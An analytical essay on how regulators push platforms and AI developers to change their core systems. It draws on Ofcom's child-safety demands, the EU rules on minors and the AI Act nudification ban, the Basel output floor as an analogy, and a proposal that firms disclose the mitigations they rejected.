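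Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that about seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 recalled encountering harmful content, both before the duties began (March and April 2025) and after (November and December 2025). The figure in the later survey was 73% over four weeks. When asked about one particular instance, just over a third said they had been scrolling through their feed, the most common route.

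These results are discouraging, but the measure is crude because it counts a child who saw one harmful post in four weeks the same as a child who saw fifty. Platforms could have halved the harmful content in their feeds without changing the 73%. The figure also covers online games and other places outside feeds, and the second survey began only about four months after the duties took effect.

The companies' replies to Ofcom show more directly what they were willing to change. On 12 March 2026, Ofcom sent four demands to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and gave them seven weeks to respond. Not every demand was a priority for every service.

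| Ofcom's demand | Does the law or code name the measure? | Main response | Type of change offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop adult strangers contacting children | Yes | Snap adopted all the recommended measures; Meta and Roblox offered some new protections | Mostly access limits and default settings |
| Make children's feeds safer | Yes, but not how to build it | Meta extended Instagram's content settings to Facebook; TikTok and YouTube offered nothing significant | Probably a peripheral fix |
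| Assess new features before children get them | Yes, but not advance notice to Ofcom in every case | All but TikTok agreed to notify Ofcom of these assessments; TikTok will do so "where required" | Internal process |
| Keep out children below the minimum age | Not explicitly | No commitment that convinced Ofcom | Access limit |

Naming a measure seems to help when the measure is an access limit or a default setting. Snap agreed to block adult strangers from contacting children by default and to stop encouraging children to add people they don't know. The ten most popular pornography sites in the UK have all introduced age checks. By contrast, the Act doesn't explicitly require a platform to enforce its own minimum age, and Ofcom found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one of five large services with a minimum age of 13. That figure somewhat overstates the problem because YouTube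 lets younger children use supervised accounts.

Snap's new protections apply only in the UK, according to Ofcom (2026). One would expect this from a firm that wants to satisfy one regulator at the lowest cost, although Snap may extend the protections later.

Naming the measure achieved least for feeds. TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. Meta said its content settings would limit teenagers to more age-appropriate posts, but it could do that with a filter, without changing the ranking formula. Ofcom stressed that it was describing the companies' willingness to change and hadn't assessed whether they were complying with the Act.

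The refusals are a little surprising under the simple model of a firm's choice. The invented platform, with €20 billion in revenue, could spend €20 million on user controls with a 20% chance of rejection, or €400 million on a redesign that follows the code and has almost no risk of rejection. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, or €2 billion here. With the maximum fine, the controls would have an expected cost of €420 million (20 + 0.2 × 2,000), slightly more than the redesign. Confining the redesign to the UK would make it much cheaper. If the real costs are similar, TikTok and YouTube expect a smaller penalty, think one is unlikely, or believe that their feeds already comply.

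Their expectations may change. *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) describes a formal case that Ofcom opened on 16 July 2026 into harmful content and TikTok's methods for working out which users are children. Ofcom expected gathering and analysing the evidence to take at least three months, and opening the case doesn't mean it had found a breach.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are more specific about ranking. They advise platforms to rely more on what children say they want to see and less on tracked behaviour, and to switch off features such as autoplay by default. They aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform protects minors well enough under the DSA. Meta says it has "fully integrated" them, but nobody has published evidence that a feed changed as a result. Sixteen months after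 the guidelines appeared, the Commission was still asking TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences.

### Rules that cap the benefit of discretion

Bank regulators have tried to make the firm's choice matter less with the *output floor*, a Basel rule that keeps a bank's risk-weighted total from falling below 72.5% of the standard figure when the bank uses its own models. Suppose the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. If the minimum capital requirement is 8%, the bank would need €8 billion of capital under the standard weights and €4.8 billion under its models. The floor raises its total to €72.5 billion and its requirement to €5.8 billion.

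A bank in this position gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. The floor also makes it cheaper to correct an optimistic model. If the bank recalibrates and its models give €70 billion, it still needs €5.8 billion of capital. Without the floor, the same correction would have raised its capital requirement by €800 million. The rule therefore removes a reason to avoid changing the core model, without requiring the bank to build its models in a particular way.

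But a bank at the floor has less reason to measure risk well, since a more accurate model no longer reduces its capital requirement. It may prefer riskier loans, because loans to two companies with the same standard weight require the same capital at the floor, and the riskier company pays more interest.

In the EU, the floor started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The UK is due to introduce its version in January 2027. The bank in the example is at 60% of the standard total, so the EU floor wouldn't affect it yet. It is too early to know whether banks near the floor will report risk more honestly.

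A regulator could apply the same idea to platforms' risk reports. For example, it might let a platform's own measures lower a risk rating by at most one level, unless outside tests justified a larger reduction.

### Rules that forbid a function

A ban seems to leave a firm no choice. The EU's ban on AI *nudification*, the creation of intimate images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

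The European Union regulation bans apps designed to undress people in photographs without their consent, and the company has to take such an app off the market whatever mitigations it adds. The regulation bans a general image generator only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The developer of a general system can therefore choose its own mitigations.

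The regulation's recitals suggest eight kinds of safeguard. Two of them, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, are core changes. The other six act around the model:

- safe prompt design and output controls;
- guardrails on users' prompts;
- content classifiers and filters;
- limits on use;
- detection of abuse;
- procedures for reporting and removing images.

Like the measures in Article 35 of the DSA, these safeguards have no order of preference. But the regulation sets a more demanding test of whether they work. They should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, even when users try foreseeable workarounds. The developer must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

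A regulator can check much of this from outside. If testers try 1,000 prompts and 40 of them produce a prohibited image, the safeguards are failing, regardless of what the developer has documented. The developer can leave its core model unchanged if its filters pass the test, but may have to retrain the model if they keep failing. The ban is therefore closer to an outcome standard than to an order to change the model.

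The ban is only days old, so nobody can yet know how firms will respond to it. X restricted Grok in January, long before the ban applied, so those restrictions aren't evidence of its effect. Enforcement may be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

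### The case for leaving the choice to firms

Coglianese and Crum think most fixed rules suit AI badly. They prefer "leashes", flexible duties to plan, test and monitor under human supervision, to "guardrails" that set limits in advance. AI firms usually know more about their systems than a regulator does. The systems range from cancer screening to film recommendations, so a single design standard won't fit them all. Developers also change them quickly enough to make a detailed rule outdated.

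Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they target. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model could still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban might stop its developer from finding and correcting the problem. A ban on using viewing time in a feed could fail in a similar way.

They cite Bennear's finding that toxic releases fell under planning laws, and research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the US introduced food-safety planning. But in those industries a better process could also save money or protect a brand, so the results don't show that a platform would give up advertising revenue because it had to write a plan.

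Coglianese and Crum also leave more room for intervention than their metaphor suggests. They accept that a narrow, well-understood risk can justify a specific rule, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis helpline details when someone asks how to harm themselves. They want regulators to ask whether a social media algorithm simply maximises watch time or engagement. If a firm performs poorly, a regulator could demand more frequent monitoring, or even require approval of its management plan. A regulator following this advice would at least have to discuss the core model with the firm.

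Supporters of ranked measures can answer that a regulator needs to know much less to rank measures than to write a design standard. The regulator doesn't have to know how to retrain a hiring model to make the provider show why it couldn't fix the model and used a warning instead. A ranking also goes out of date slowly, since the hierarchy of controls works as well for a new industrial robot as for an old solvent bath.

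Outcome measures leave firms even more freedom. A regulator could limit the share of teenagers who see ten or more dieting videos in an hour, and let the platform meet the limit with a cap on repeated topics, a penalty in the ranking formula or a new objective. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow jobs such as automatic braking in cars, but doubt that such tests can cover general-purpose models, whose harmful outputs may be too numerous or too hard to define.

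The best argument against ranking mitigations in law is that the law could put the wrong one first. Sometimes a classifier suits a hosted chatbot better than retraining, and an overlay suits a bank that has no data on a new risk. A law that always required the core change first would push both firms towards a worse choice. Outcome measures can be gamed, because a platform judged on sessions of ten dieting videos might just reduce them to nine.

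These are good reasons not to rank core changes first for every AI product. They are weaker reasons to reject a ranking that a firm can depart from when its own tests favour another measure. A regulator hardly needs a ranking where it can count the harm, as with nudified images, because it can reject any measure that doesn't work.

### Making firms explain what they rejected

For harms that are harder to count, a middle course would let firms choose their mitigations but require them to report which core changes they considered, what each would have done and why they rejected it. The UK code does part of this. A firm that departs from the recommended measures must record how its alternative meets the duty, but it doesn't have to disclose a better measure that it turned down.

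A useful entry would be short and specific. To use invented figures, a platform might report that it halved the weight on viewing time for 1% of its teenage users for six weeks. It might add that long runs of videos on one sensitive theme fell by 30%, that time spent in the app fell by 3%, and that managers rejected the change because of the lost time. A regulator could then judge whether the 3% loss was disproportionate, and would also have evidence on all three conditions for avoidance.

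Such a duty could change some decisions before a regulator read anything. Like the factories that had to study their use of chemicals, a firm might find a cheap change worth making. If a change remained expensive, the firm could at least no longer claim not to know whether the change worked.

Firms might report on weak alternatives that they picked in order to reject. Managers might also avoid testing anything that could look bad in a lawsuit, and lawyers would edit the reports closely. Showing the full entries only to the regulator would help protect trade secrets, but a court might still order the company to hand them over. Small firms may not have enough users to run a useful experiment, so the duty makes most sense for the largest platforms and AI developers.

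Someone would also have to read the reports. Ofcom received more than a hundred risk assessments at its request and found unacceptable problems in many of them. After its feedback, many services amended their risk levels, and Snap made significant changes to several of its ratings. A regulator with enough staff can therefore get a firm to correct its risk assessment, but children still reported about as much harmful content as before.

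Regulators could name one core change that every large platform has to test, such as halving the weight on viewing time. This would make it harder for platforms to choose only weak alternatives. Each platform could keep its old formula if the results justified it.
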